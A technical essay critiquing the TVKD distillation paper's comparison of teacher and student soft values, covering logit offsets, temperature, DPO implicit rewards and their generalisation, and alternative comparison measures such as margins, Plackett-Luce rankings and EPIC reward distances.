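Text has no obvious anchor. The token that ends a response is available at every position, so one could declare that stopping always earns a reward of zero. Since the value after stopping is also zero, the equation for implicit reward then gives

V(s) = −β log [π(end|s)/π_ref(end|s)].

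Under this rule, a partial response has a high value if training made the model less likely to stop there. This is reasonable in the middle of a sentence, but the rule also gives the same reward for stopping after an excellent answer as after a useless one, so any difference in reward between the two answers has to come from the earlier tokens.

Another possible rule is closer to how people rate answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback awards the learned reward only once, when the response is complete. If every earlier token has an underlying reward of zero, then by the same equation V must rise at each token by that token's implicit reward. This determines all the values apart from one constant per prompt. After "good" in the example, V would rise by 0.45, but it falls by 0.51 in model A and rises by 1.49 in model B, so neither model's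 logits satisfy this rule. Both rules give definite values, computed from probabilities without using the level of the logits.

The difference between two policies' values at the same state does not depend on such a choice, because an offset adds the same amount to that state's value under every policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that behaviour identifies these differences without any normalisation. The teacher's behaviour therefore determines how much better its way of continuing a text is than the student's, under the reward implied by that behaviour. Kwon and colleagues instead compared the levels of two soft-value functions, and those levels do depend on the choice.

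### Soft values from stored probabilities

The TVKD paper mentions both saved logits and saved top-50 probabilities, which give very different soft values. Computing the soft value from probabilities, with log π(a|s) as Q and β = 1, gives log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0 at every position, for every model. Kwon and colleagues report non-zero divergences, so they cannot have computed both models' values this way from complete distributions.

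At other values of β the result is not zero:

V(s) = β log Σ π(a|s)^(1/β) = (β − 1) H(s).

Here H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/β, which measures uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and log n when n tokens are equally likely. The Rényi entropy of order α is (log Σ π^α)/(1 − α), which approaches the ordinary entropy as α approaches 1.

With β = 2 and two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, the sum of the square roots of the probabilities is 1.414 and V is 2 log 1.414, or 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.265 and V is 0.47. The more uncertain position has the higher V, whether or not the tokens lead to good answers. Kwon and colleagues describe V as a soft measure of the number of high-quality choices. Computed this way with β = 2, V does measure the number of choices, since n equally likely tokens give V = log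 n, but it reflects their quality only as far as the model's probabilities do.

With β = 0.05, the setting used to train the teacher, the ranking reverses and the confident position has the higher value. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give V = −0.66, while 0.9 and 0.1 give V = −0.11. On this reading, whether a high value means doubt or confidence depends on the unreported β used in the value comparison.

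Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens also changes V more at β = 2 than at β = 1, because taking square roots gives unlikely tokens more relative weight. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.96 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.04 equally. The full sum gives V = 3.98, but the top 50 tokens alone give 0.51.

Logits contain everything that probabilities do, plus a level. Write L(s) for log Σ exp(ℓ(s, a)), the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Each logit is then log π(a|s) + L(s), and the soft value computed from raw logits splits into two parts:

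V(s) = L(s) + (β − 1) H(s).

The second part depends only on the model's probabilities. Two models that agree on it are similarly uncertain at the same positions, and a student could learn this by matching its teacher's outputs. The offset enters through the first part, L(s). If soft values contain anything that cannot be inferred from behaviour, it has to be in L(s).

### Logits combined with the wrong temperature

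A softmax divides the logits by its temperature before taking their exponentials. Language models normally train with a temperature of 1. DPO also computes its log-probabilities at that temperature and uses β only to multiply the result. Therefore, as the worked example showed, combining raw logits with any β other than 1 gives the soft value of a policy that the model doesn't follow.

The film logits, 2, 1 and 0, show how much this matters at the values of β in the TVKD paper.

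| Used as Q | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logits | 2.00 | 2.41 | 3.36 |
| β times the logits | 0.12 | 2.41 | 4.82 |
| Log-probabilities | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

All nine cells describe the same model at the same position. With raw logits and β = 2, the formula implies a policy that picks "good" 51 per cent of the time and "bad" 19 per cent, but the model picks "good" 67 per cent of the time and "bad" 9 per cent.

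Kwon and colleagues also write the formula in three different ways. Their lemma has β both inside and outside the logarithm, as in the standard definition, but the last line of its proof drops the outer β. Their list of alternative teacher signals gives the soft value with no β. For the film logits at β = 2, these versions give 3.36, 1.68 and 2.41 respectively. The differences may be mistakes only in the text, but the value comparison depends on which version the code used.

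Two models' values are also not directly comparable if each model's values use its own β. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), the scale of the reward and the temperature are not separately identified, because doubling both leaves the policy the same. The usual remedy is to fix the temperature at 1 and measure all rewards in the resulting units. The TVKD teacher was trained with β = 0.05 and the best TVKD student with β = 2. If Q is β times the logits, identical logits in the two models would give the student soft values 40 times as large as the teacher's. The values would have to be put on a common scale before they could be compared.

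### Whether logits mean more in practice

A defender of the value comparison can accept all of this and still argue that real models are not arbitrary members of their equivalence classes. A particular training process produces their logits and may give them a meaningful level. Research on "endogenous" rewards, which are derived from a model's own outputs without a separate reward model, treats logits as Q-values, and its methods work.

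*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the logits of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning "can be treated as a Q-function". Inverse soft Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, maximises a sum of terms Q(s, a) − V(s′) along the expert's responses. In text, the values cancel from step to step, and the sum becomes the ordinary log-likelihood of the expert's tokens. The paper then defines a reward for each token as its log-probability under the fully fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. When Li and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in an arithmetic problem about overtime pay, the reward was low at the wrong digit. Further training on this reward improved four fine-tuned models of four to eight billion parameters.

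This is good evidence that log-probabilities contain useful information about individual tokens, which is compatible with the identification argument. Li and colleagues deliberately removed V from their reward, partly to avoid having to estimate values, and they state that the reward is unique only up to shaping. Their proof supports the objection, because log-likelihood is the same for every choice of offset. Even if fine-tuning is equivalent to learning Q, it therefore does not determine Q's level.

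*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the defender needs. It assumes that a pretrained model's logits are soft Q-values, computes V from them and uses V in a reward for reasoning steps. This reward improves accuracy by 8.5 to 14.2 per cent over other endogenous rewards. However, V cancels out of the formula. The basic reward for a token contains V(s) − γV(s′), where γ discounts later steps, and the added shaping term contains γV(s′) − V(s). The final reward consists of a log-probability and some KL divergences. The gains therefore cannot show whether V is meaningful, because the reward would be the same with any other V.

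Some training methods constrain the offset. Chen and colleagues' loss includes the squared distance between two sets of logits, which grows if their levels differ. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) recasts inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary likelihood training plus a temporal-difference term. This kind of term ties the Q-value at one position to the soft value at the next, so the levels can no longer vary freely. The defender's argument would be much stronger for models trained in these ways. The TVKD student was not trained in either way, since its loss depends on the student only through log-probabilities.

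### What pretraining does to the offset

Ordinary next-token training doesn't push the overall level of the logits up or down. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss. The same is true of DPO and TVKD. The level still moves as a side effect of training, because the logits share parameters and changing some of them changes the rest.

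Some developers add a penalty called z-loss, mainly to keep training stable. It equals L(s)² times a small constant, which Google set to 0.0001 for its PaLM model in 2022. The penalty does act on the level, pulling L(s) towards zero at every position. Models trained this way would have similar offsets, which seems to be what the defender wants. But at β = 1 the soft value equals L(s), so if the penalty worked perfectly, every model's soft values would be zero, and a student would match its teacher exactly even if the two had opposite preferences. At any other β, only the multiple of the Rényi entropy would remain, and that depends only on the probabilities. Kwon and colleagues do not discuss whether their models were trained with such a penalty.

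Their models probably do share much of their offset for another reason, which is their common ancestry. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B, the student, by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, the teacher's base model, and training it partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. The teacher's preference training was short, with two epochs over about 7,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 110 updates, at a low learning rate. The level of its logits was therefore probably mostly set before preference training began, and common ancestry alone could give a student a similar level.

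Common ancestry can't explain the gap between the two students, though, because both presumably started from the same fine-tuned model, so something in their training made the TVKD student's divergence slightly lower. The teacher may have changed the student's probabilities, in which case a comparison of outputs should also show the change, or the level of the student's logits may have drifted toward the teacher's, which the loss didn't reward. In the experiment with different teachers, the benefit on MT-Bench shrank when the teacher had only supervised fine-tuning, which gives some support to the idea that soft values carry information about preferences. But preference training changes both a teacher's probabilities and the level of its logits, so the useful information could lie in either. Kwon and colleagues could find out by reporting L(s) and the entropy term separately for the teacher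 and both students, which would need no new training.

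## The view that agreement on given responses may not reach beyond their wording

Even if researchers had a way to fix the logit offset, and a student's values then matched its teacher's on every preferred response in the training set, the two models might not share a standard of judgement. Such a standard also has to cover rejected responses and unfamiliar text, which Kwon and colleagues left out of their comparison.

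### What preferred responses leave out

Suppose a prompt has three possible one-word answers, and the people who labelled the data preferred "yes" to "no". With β = 1, a reference model, a teacher and a student could look like this:

| Answer | Reference probability | Teacher probability | Student probability | Teacher's implicit reward | Student's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
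| perhaps | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.29 | −2.71 |
| no (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.48 | −1.10 | 0.47 |

The teacher and the student agree exactly on the preferred answer, "yes". Their soft values can also agree, because at β = 1 these depend only on the level of the logits. But the teacher's implicit rewards give a margin of 1.32, which predicts that people choose "yes" over "no" 79 per cent of the time, while the student's give −0.25, which predicts 44 per cent. The models differ only in how they divide the other half of the probability, so comparing them on "yes" alone cannot reveal this difference. The same can happen with longer responses, because a preferred and a rejected response share positions only up to the first token at which they differ, and after that the theory allows any values on either branch.

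A student trained with DPO would rarely misrank its own training pairs, because the loss penalises misranking. The labels alone are therefore enough to make models agree on these pairs, which makes the pairs a poor place to look for a teacher's influence. Agreement on them can also hide differences on new pairs. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, two kinds of reward model both ranked more than 99 per cent of their training pairs correctly, but on new pairs from the same source one was right 75 per cent of the time and the other 65 per cent.

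What a student learns also depends on the rejected response in each pair. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, used a large model's correct solutions to programming problems as preferred responses and varied only the source of the incorrect ones. A 14-billion-parameter student's success rate on new problems rose from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent when the incorrect solutions came from a one-billion-parameter model instead of a model the student's own size. When the rejected responses were gibberish, students gained little more from the pairs than from further training on the preferred responses alone.

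### Why preferred responses can lose probability

DPO does not even have to make preferred responses more probable. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues explained why the implicit rewards of both responses can fall while the margin between them grows. Averaged over what the reference model would write, the implicit reward equals

−β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This average is zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. For the teacher in the table, it is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.29 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about −0.15. Developers often prepare a model for DPO by training it to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset. Those responses are then typical of the reference model, so their average implicit reward has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this step, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

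This explanation only partly covers the TVKD models, because they imitated a separate set of responses. Preparation is also not the only cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the preferred token's probability fell by 21 to 96 percentage points. They found similar drops in models that had skipped the preparation. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 to 1 per cent, while that of "Yes" rose.

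The cause is the matrix that turns the network's internal representation into logits. Each training step moves the representation along the difference between the preferred token's row and the rejected token's row. If the two rows are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving along the remaining direction can raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's. This can make a model less safe. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

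*DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports the fall in probability on a test set, for both preferred and rejected responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a condition for it. A DPO step lowers the probability of a response if the response wins its comparisons less often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and raises it if the response wins more often.

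The implicit reward of a preferred response is still worth measuring. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for a tool-using agent. In that comparison, checking that correct responses kept a positive implicit reward was more informative than the margin for choosing which version to deploy. But when preferred responses lose probability, it matters a great deal which responses gain it, and two models with identical scores on the preferred responses can differ completely in which ones do.

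### How implicit rewards depend on tokens

The choice of sample would matter less if a model's implicit rewards carried over to paraphrases of a response. Noam Razin and three other researchers studied this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing implicit and explicit reward models. An explicit reward model computes the reward u·h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the whole response and u is a list of weights. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

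One of the four, Yong Lin, had already co-written *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which found that implicit and explicit reward models ranked new pairs about equally well when the pairs came from the same source as the training data. On data from other sources, the explicit models did better in more than 90 per cent of the comparisons.

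The later paper explains the gap by following a single training step. To keep the algebra simple, the researchers assume that training changes only the last layer, which is u for the explicit model and the output matrix for the implicit one. A step on the pair (x, y_w, y_l) then changes the explicit reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′ by

η g h(x′, y′)·[h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)],

where η is the learning rate and g is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the network represents the new response more like the preferred one than like the rejected one. These representations reflect meaning, so a response in entirely different words can benefit.

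For implicit rewards, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. In the simplest case, each response is a one-token answer to the same prompt. Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.4, "no" and "never" each have 0.1, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". One training step raises the logit of "yes" by a small amount c, lowers that of "no" by c and leaves the other two unchanged. Because "yes" is more probable than "no", the softmax's denominator grows, which lowers every log-probability by 0.3c. The net changes are +0.7c for "yes", −1.3c for "no", and −0.3c for both "sure" and "never". The implicit reward of "sure" therefore falls by as much as that of "never", even though "sure" means the same as the preferred answer.

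For longer responses, the formula sums these effects over every pair of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. Where the contexts are similar, a token that matches the preferred response raises the new response's reward. A different token can lower it, most of all when each token was likely in the other's place, as synonyms usually are.

The paper's second theorem proves this under three assumptions: only the last layer trains, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. With a small enough learning rate, both then fit the training data perfectly. But on pairs of answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5, because all implicit rewards start at zero, each tie counts as half right, and every step changes the rewards of two unseen tokens by the same amount,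 as with "sure" and "never". The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the widest-margin boundary between preferred and rejected training responses would rank correctly, so it does better if the representations are well organised.

These assumptions are restrictive, since real responses share many tokens and real training changes the whole network. The theorem also concerns new responses, not new prompts. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

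### Tests on paraphrases and new domains

The researchers then ran experiments in which they trained the whole network. In the first, they trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. The responses came from a short list of fixed sentences, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". The table shows the average accuracy over the four models and three random seeds.

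| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses, new prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased responses, training prompts | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased responses, new prompts | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is far below both chance and the 0.5 in the theorem. The choice of test sentences may explain this. Half of the rejected training sentences began with "My judgement", and both of the preferred paraphrases began with "My response". If training had made "My" an improbable first word, the implicit reward would be too low for the right answer every time. That would support the claim that implicit rewards depend on specific tokens, but the size of the failure would then depend on a few words in a very small set of sentences.

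A larger experiment used six models of one to eight billion parameters, including instruction-tuned relatives of the Llama models in the TVKD study. The researchers trained them on either 2,000 pairs of chat responses or 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the chat responses. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

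| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | The same pairs in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| Chat | The same pairs in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardBench | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Chat | Mathematics, RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Chat | Code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
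| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Mathematics, RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Code | 0.604 | 0.740 |

The chat results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by almost the same amount, 0.065 and 0.067, and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more. The implicit models were already less accurate than the explicit ones on new chat pairs in their original wording. The researchers attribute this gap to the new pairs resembling the training pairs in content but not in phrasing, which is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. The mathematics results support their view most clearly. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models were barely better than chance on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, while the explicit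 models ranked nearly all of them correctly.

In new domains, however, implicit rewards trained on chat did as well as explicit ones on one set of mathematics problems and clearly better on the other and on code. The researchers leave the reason open. The finding contrasts with the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which implicit rewards trained on summaries of Reddit posts were worse than explicit ones at judging summaries of news articles. Implicit rewards can therefore carry over to quite different material, but it is difficult to predict when they will.

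### Judging without generating

Another explanation for weak implicit rewards is that the same model has to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on ten-point networks, with valid routes as preferred responses and invalid routes as rejected ones.

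On new networks, the model's implicit rewards identified the valid route in 99.3 per cent of pairs, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0 per cent. But when the researchers sampled one answer for every network, including those in the training set, the model produced no valid routes.

This is possible because an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how large that probability is. The researchers prove that a model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would still almost never write one. A student could therefore learn much of a teacher's ability to judge responses without writing noticeably better ones.

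### From reward models to teachers and students

Later work suggests that the problem lies partly in how implicit rewards are trained. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested these rewards on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. DPO rewards came close to an explicit reward model at choosing the best of several solutions written by the model that had supplied the training data. When the task was to find the faulty step in solutions with a different format, DPO rewards did worse than the explicit model with three of four base models and about the same with the fourth. For example, with the smallest Qwen model, the DPO rewards scored 27.8 out of 100 and the explicit model scored 38.2. The task changed along with the format, so format alone may not explain the gap.

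Gao and colleagues argue that log-probability ratios can be suitable rewards. DPO, however, constrains only their total over a complete response, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well. Gao and colleagues instead trained the running total at every position to predict whether the solution would end correctly, which raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 39.1. This running total is a sum of log-ratios, not a soft value, but the result is relevant to TVKD because TVKD's loss, like DPO's, does not train the student's values at partial responses.

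These experiments all compare kinds of reward model, whereas Kwon and colleagues compared a teacher with its students. The teacher and the students all have implicit rewards, so they may all depend on wording, possibly in the same way. In the experiment with fixed sentences, four different language models ranked nearly every paraphrased pair wrongly, and so agreed with one another on nearly all of them. A teacher and a student could likewise agree on new wording because both respond to the same superficial cue.

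The experiments also measured implicit rewards, not soft values, but the simplified analysis can be applied to soft values. In the example with "yes" and "sure", the training step raises the soft value at β = 1 by 0.3c, the same amount it subtracts from every log-probability. At another position with a similar representation, the change is proportional to the probability of "yes" there minus the probability of "no". If neither word is a likely continuation, the soft value hardly changes, however good or bad the preceding text is. Soft values would therefore also depend on the tokens in the training pairs, at least when only the last layer is trained.

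Testing this in fully trained networks would take fairly little work. Kwon and colleagues could paraphrase both responses in a set of unseen pairs and run the teacher, the TVKD student and the DPO student on the paraphrases. If the TVKD student had learned more than the wording of its training data, its margins and changes in value should stay closer to the teacher's than the DPO student's do.

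## How two sets of value estimates can be compared

Kwon and colleagues did not report how they converted soft values into the distributions required for a KL divergence. Different methods can rank two students in opposite orders of closeness to the teacher, and the meaning of the published figures (1.245 for the DPO student and 1.202 for the TVKD student) depends on which one they used.

### Turning soft values into distributions

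One option is to apply a softmax over the positions of a response, which gives the most weight to the positions with the highest values. Another is to pool each model's values from all positions, sort them into bins and compare the two histograms. A third is to fit a normal curve to each model's pooled values and compare the curves.

Suppose a response has three positions, at which the teacher's soft values are 2, 1 and 0. The table compares three possible students with this teacher. It uses bins one unit wide and puts the teacher's distribution first in each KL divergence.

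| Student's values | Softmax over positions | Pooled histogram | Normal curves | Correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 11, 10 | 0 | infinite | 75 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.16 | infinite | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The student with values 0, 1 and 2 reverses the teacher's order. It still gets a perfect score with both the histogram and the normal curves, because pooling discards which value belongs to which position. The same would happen if a student's values on one response matched the teacher's on a different response.

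The softmax comparison does detect the reversed order. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the softmax, so the student with values 12, 11 and 10 gets a divergence of 0. Changing the scale does affect it. The values 4, 2 and 0 rise and fall where the teacher's do, yet the divergence is 0.16 with the teacher first and 0.12 with the student first. The softmax also gives low values very little weight. If the teacher's values were 10, 0 and 0 and the student's were 10, 3 and 0, the divergence with the teacher first would be below 0.001, even though the student's second value is off by 3.

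For the softmax, one can work out roughly what the published figures would mean. Write d(s) for the student's value minus the teacher's at position s, and p(s) for the teacher's softmax weight there. The divergence is then

KL = log Σ p(s) exp(d(s)) − Σ p(s) d(s).

If the differences d(s) are roughly normal under these weights, the divergence equals half their variance. A divergence of 1.245 would then correspond to a standard deviation of 1.58, and a divergence of 1.202 to 1.55. The TVKD student's values would therefore be about 2 per cent closer to the teacher's at a typical position.

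If the two divergences are instead between normal curves with the same spread, 1.245 means that the two models' average values are 1.58 standard deviations apart, and 1.202 means 1.55. The TVKD student's advantage could then come entirely from a slightly different average logit level, which doesn't affect what a model writes.

The published figures could also be comparing next-token probabilities, if "the output of the value function" refers to the logits behind it. DCKD, one of the two methods in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, trains with this kind of divergence, summing KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) over the positions of a response. This sum is well defined, and the logit offset does not affect it, but it compares policies rather than value functions. On this reading, the finding would be that the TVKD student's outputs moved towards the teacher's,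 which is the kind of similarity that Kwon and colleagues had contrasted with reward modelling. It also matters whether 1.2 is an average per token or a total per response, because a total of 1.2 over 200 tokens is only 0.006 per token.

Finally, the number may not be a true KL divergence, because software that computes the formula does not always check that its inputs sum to one. A true KL divergence is never negative, but with raw values of 2 and 1 for the teacher and 4 and 2 for the student, the formula gives −2.08.

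None of these choices solves the problem of the logit offset. The softmax over positions and a simple correlation between the two sets of values both remove an offset only if it is the same throughout the response. Training does not constrain how the offset varies from position to position, and such variation changes both results. A comparison of rewards needs either quantities that the models' behaviour determines or a procedure that cancels the offset.

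### Token log-ratios

The simplest quantity of this kind is the implicit reward of a single token, β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. *Advantage-Guided Distillation* calls this the advantage, and its other method, ADPA, computes it for the teacher. The same calculation works for a student, using a version of the student that has had only supervised training as the reference model.

In the table below, the teacher is the trained model from the earlier film example, and the student starts with different habits. β is 1, and "before" and "after" refer to preference training.

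| Token | Teacher before | Teacher after | Teacher log-ratio | Student before | Student after | Student log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| fine | 0.42 | 0.24 | −0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| bad | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

Training multiplied the odds of "good" against each of the other tokens by 2.72 in both models. Comparing the models' outputs would miss this shared effect. The next-token divergence between the trained models is 0.14 because "fine" is still the student's most likely token.

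The log-ratios also differ, by 0.25 for every token. Probabilities must sum to one, and the student initially had less probability on "good", so the same change in odds produces larger log-ratios. Subtracting each model's weighted average log-ratio at the position, using the same weights for both models, removes this difference and makes the log-ratios in the example identical.

Another measure, based on ADPA's training objective, is the average of the teacher's log-ratios weighted by the student's token probabilities. In the example, this average rises from −0.35 before the student's preference training to −0.14 afterwards, so the student has moved towards the tokens that the teacher's training favoured. ADPA computes the average on text the student has written, which is also what a deployed student would have to work from.

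Log-ratios in the middle of a response are harder to interpret. A token's implicit reward includes the change in soft value that follows it, and the theoretical soft value depends on how the reference model would continue. Two models with the same underlying reward but different reference models can therefore have different log-ratios, even after the adjustment. The intermediate soft values cancel over a complete response.

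### Margins

A margin is the difference between two responses' total underlying rewards, so a teacher and a student with the same underlying reward must have the same margins, even if one model is eight times larger and their outputs are quite different.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, used this property to train language models. They start with a separate reward model r* and any two responses to a prompt, with no need for a human label. The loss is the squared difference between the two margins:

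Loss = ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) − β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )².

The term β log Z(x) drops out, as it does in DPO. The reward model and the language model can differ in size and training settings. Fisch and colleagues also proved that minimising this loss is equivalent to the usual reinforcement learning from human feedback if the responses are sufficiently diverse.

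The same squared difference also measures how far a student's margins are from its teacher's. Unlike KL divergence, it has a natural reference point, because a supervised-only student is its own reference model and so all its margins are zero. If a trained student's average squared error is 40 per cent lower than that student's, it has reproduced a substantial part of the teacher's margins.

The size of a DPO margin can be misleading, however. Fisch and colleagues show that when each pair appears once with a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. A larger β does not prevent this, although it can affect how quickly the margin grows. A teacher that trains for longer may therefore have larger margins without being any better at judging responses.

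Reporting the correlation between the teacher's and student's margins separately from their relative size helps. Suppose the teacher's margins on three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 and the student's are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The correlation is perfect, but the student's margins are half the size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher predicts that people prefer the better response in the third pair 95 per cent of the time, and the student predicts 82 per cent. Both models give the same response the higher value in each pair, but the student's predictions are less certain.

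### Preference distributions over several responses

With more than two responses, one can compare the models' whole rankings. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* samples several responses from the student and scores each with both models. It then uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to turn each model's scores into a probability for every possible ranking. The probability that a response comes first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The same rule then applies to second place among the remaining responses, and so on.

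If the teacher's rewards for responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67, and B then ranks above C with probability 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.49. Adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

The method compares the teacher's and student's distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions, takes the KL divergence from each original to this average, and averages the two results. Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the numbers in the first table are now rewards for three responses. The student with rewards 12, 11 and 10 then has a divergence of 0 from the teacher, the student with 4, 2 and 0 has a divergence of 0.05, and the student with the order reversed has a divergence of 0.36.

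*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* computes rewards without a reference model, so they are not implicit rewards in the DPO sense. It treats the logits as Q-values and derives a total reward of log π(y|x) plus the soft value at the prompt. The soft value is the same for every response to that prompt, so it does not affect their ranking. The method then divides the log-probability by the response's length to avoid a bias against long answers, which can change the ranking. For example, a 10-token response with a log-probability of −10 has a higher total than a 40-token response with −20, but a lower average per token.

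Without a reference model, the score also reflects how common a phrasing is. In the paper's example, a model may assign a much higher probability to "pros and cons" than to "cons and pros", although the two mean the same. A teacher and student trained on similar text would share this tendency, making their scores more alike than their preferences are. The paper partly corrects the teacher's scores by presenting the responses as options in a multiple-choice question and adding the teacher's log-probability of choosing each one. For a diagnostic, dividing by a reference model's probability is another partial correction, because the reference model would usually also assign a lower probability to "cons and pros".

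The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from 6 for three responses to 24 for four and over 3.6 million for ten. A comparison can use small groups of responses and average over many prompts, much as the training method splits large groups into smaller ones.

### Reward distances that cancel shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also developed distances between reward functions, for cases where two rewards look different but lead to the same behaviour. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, reject the KL divergence and the Euclidean distance for this purpose because shaping changes both. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a thousand can move it very far from the original without changing its ranking of policies, and that a tiny reward can be very close to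 its negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first distance that avoids both problems without training a policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

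Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and A, S and S′ are an action and two states drawn independently at random. Suppose someone has shaped the reward with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for leaving s, but it lowers the subtracted average E[R(s, A, S′)] by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The average for leaving s′ cancels Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes what remains. The distance between two rewards is then

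D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between their standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones, and multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change it.

In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards with the true one. Training on the two at EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 produced policies almost as good as training on the true reward did, with average returns of about −5.5 against −5.2. Training on the two at 0.57 and 0.78 produced returns of −27 and −31.

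EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it needs a reward for jumping between any two states, such as from the middle of a film review to the middle of a recipe. No language model can make that jump, since each token only extends the text. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because they might become possible in a new environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions. For example, if a home robot teleported across a room, the reward model's score would likely be arbitrary, because the model was not trained on anything similar.

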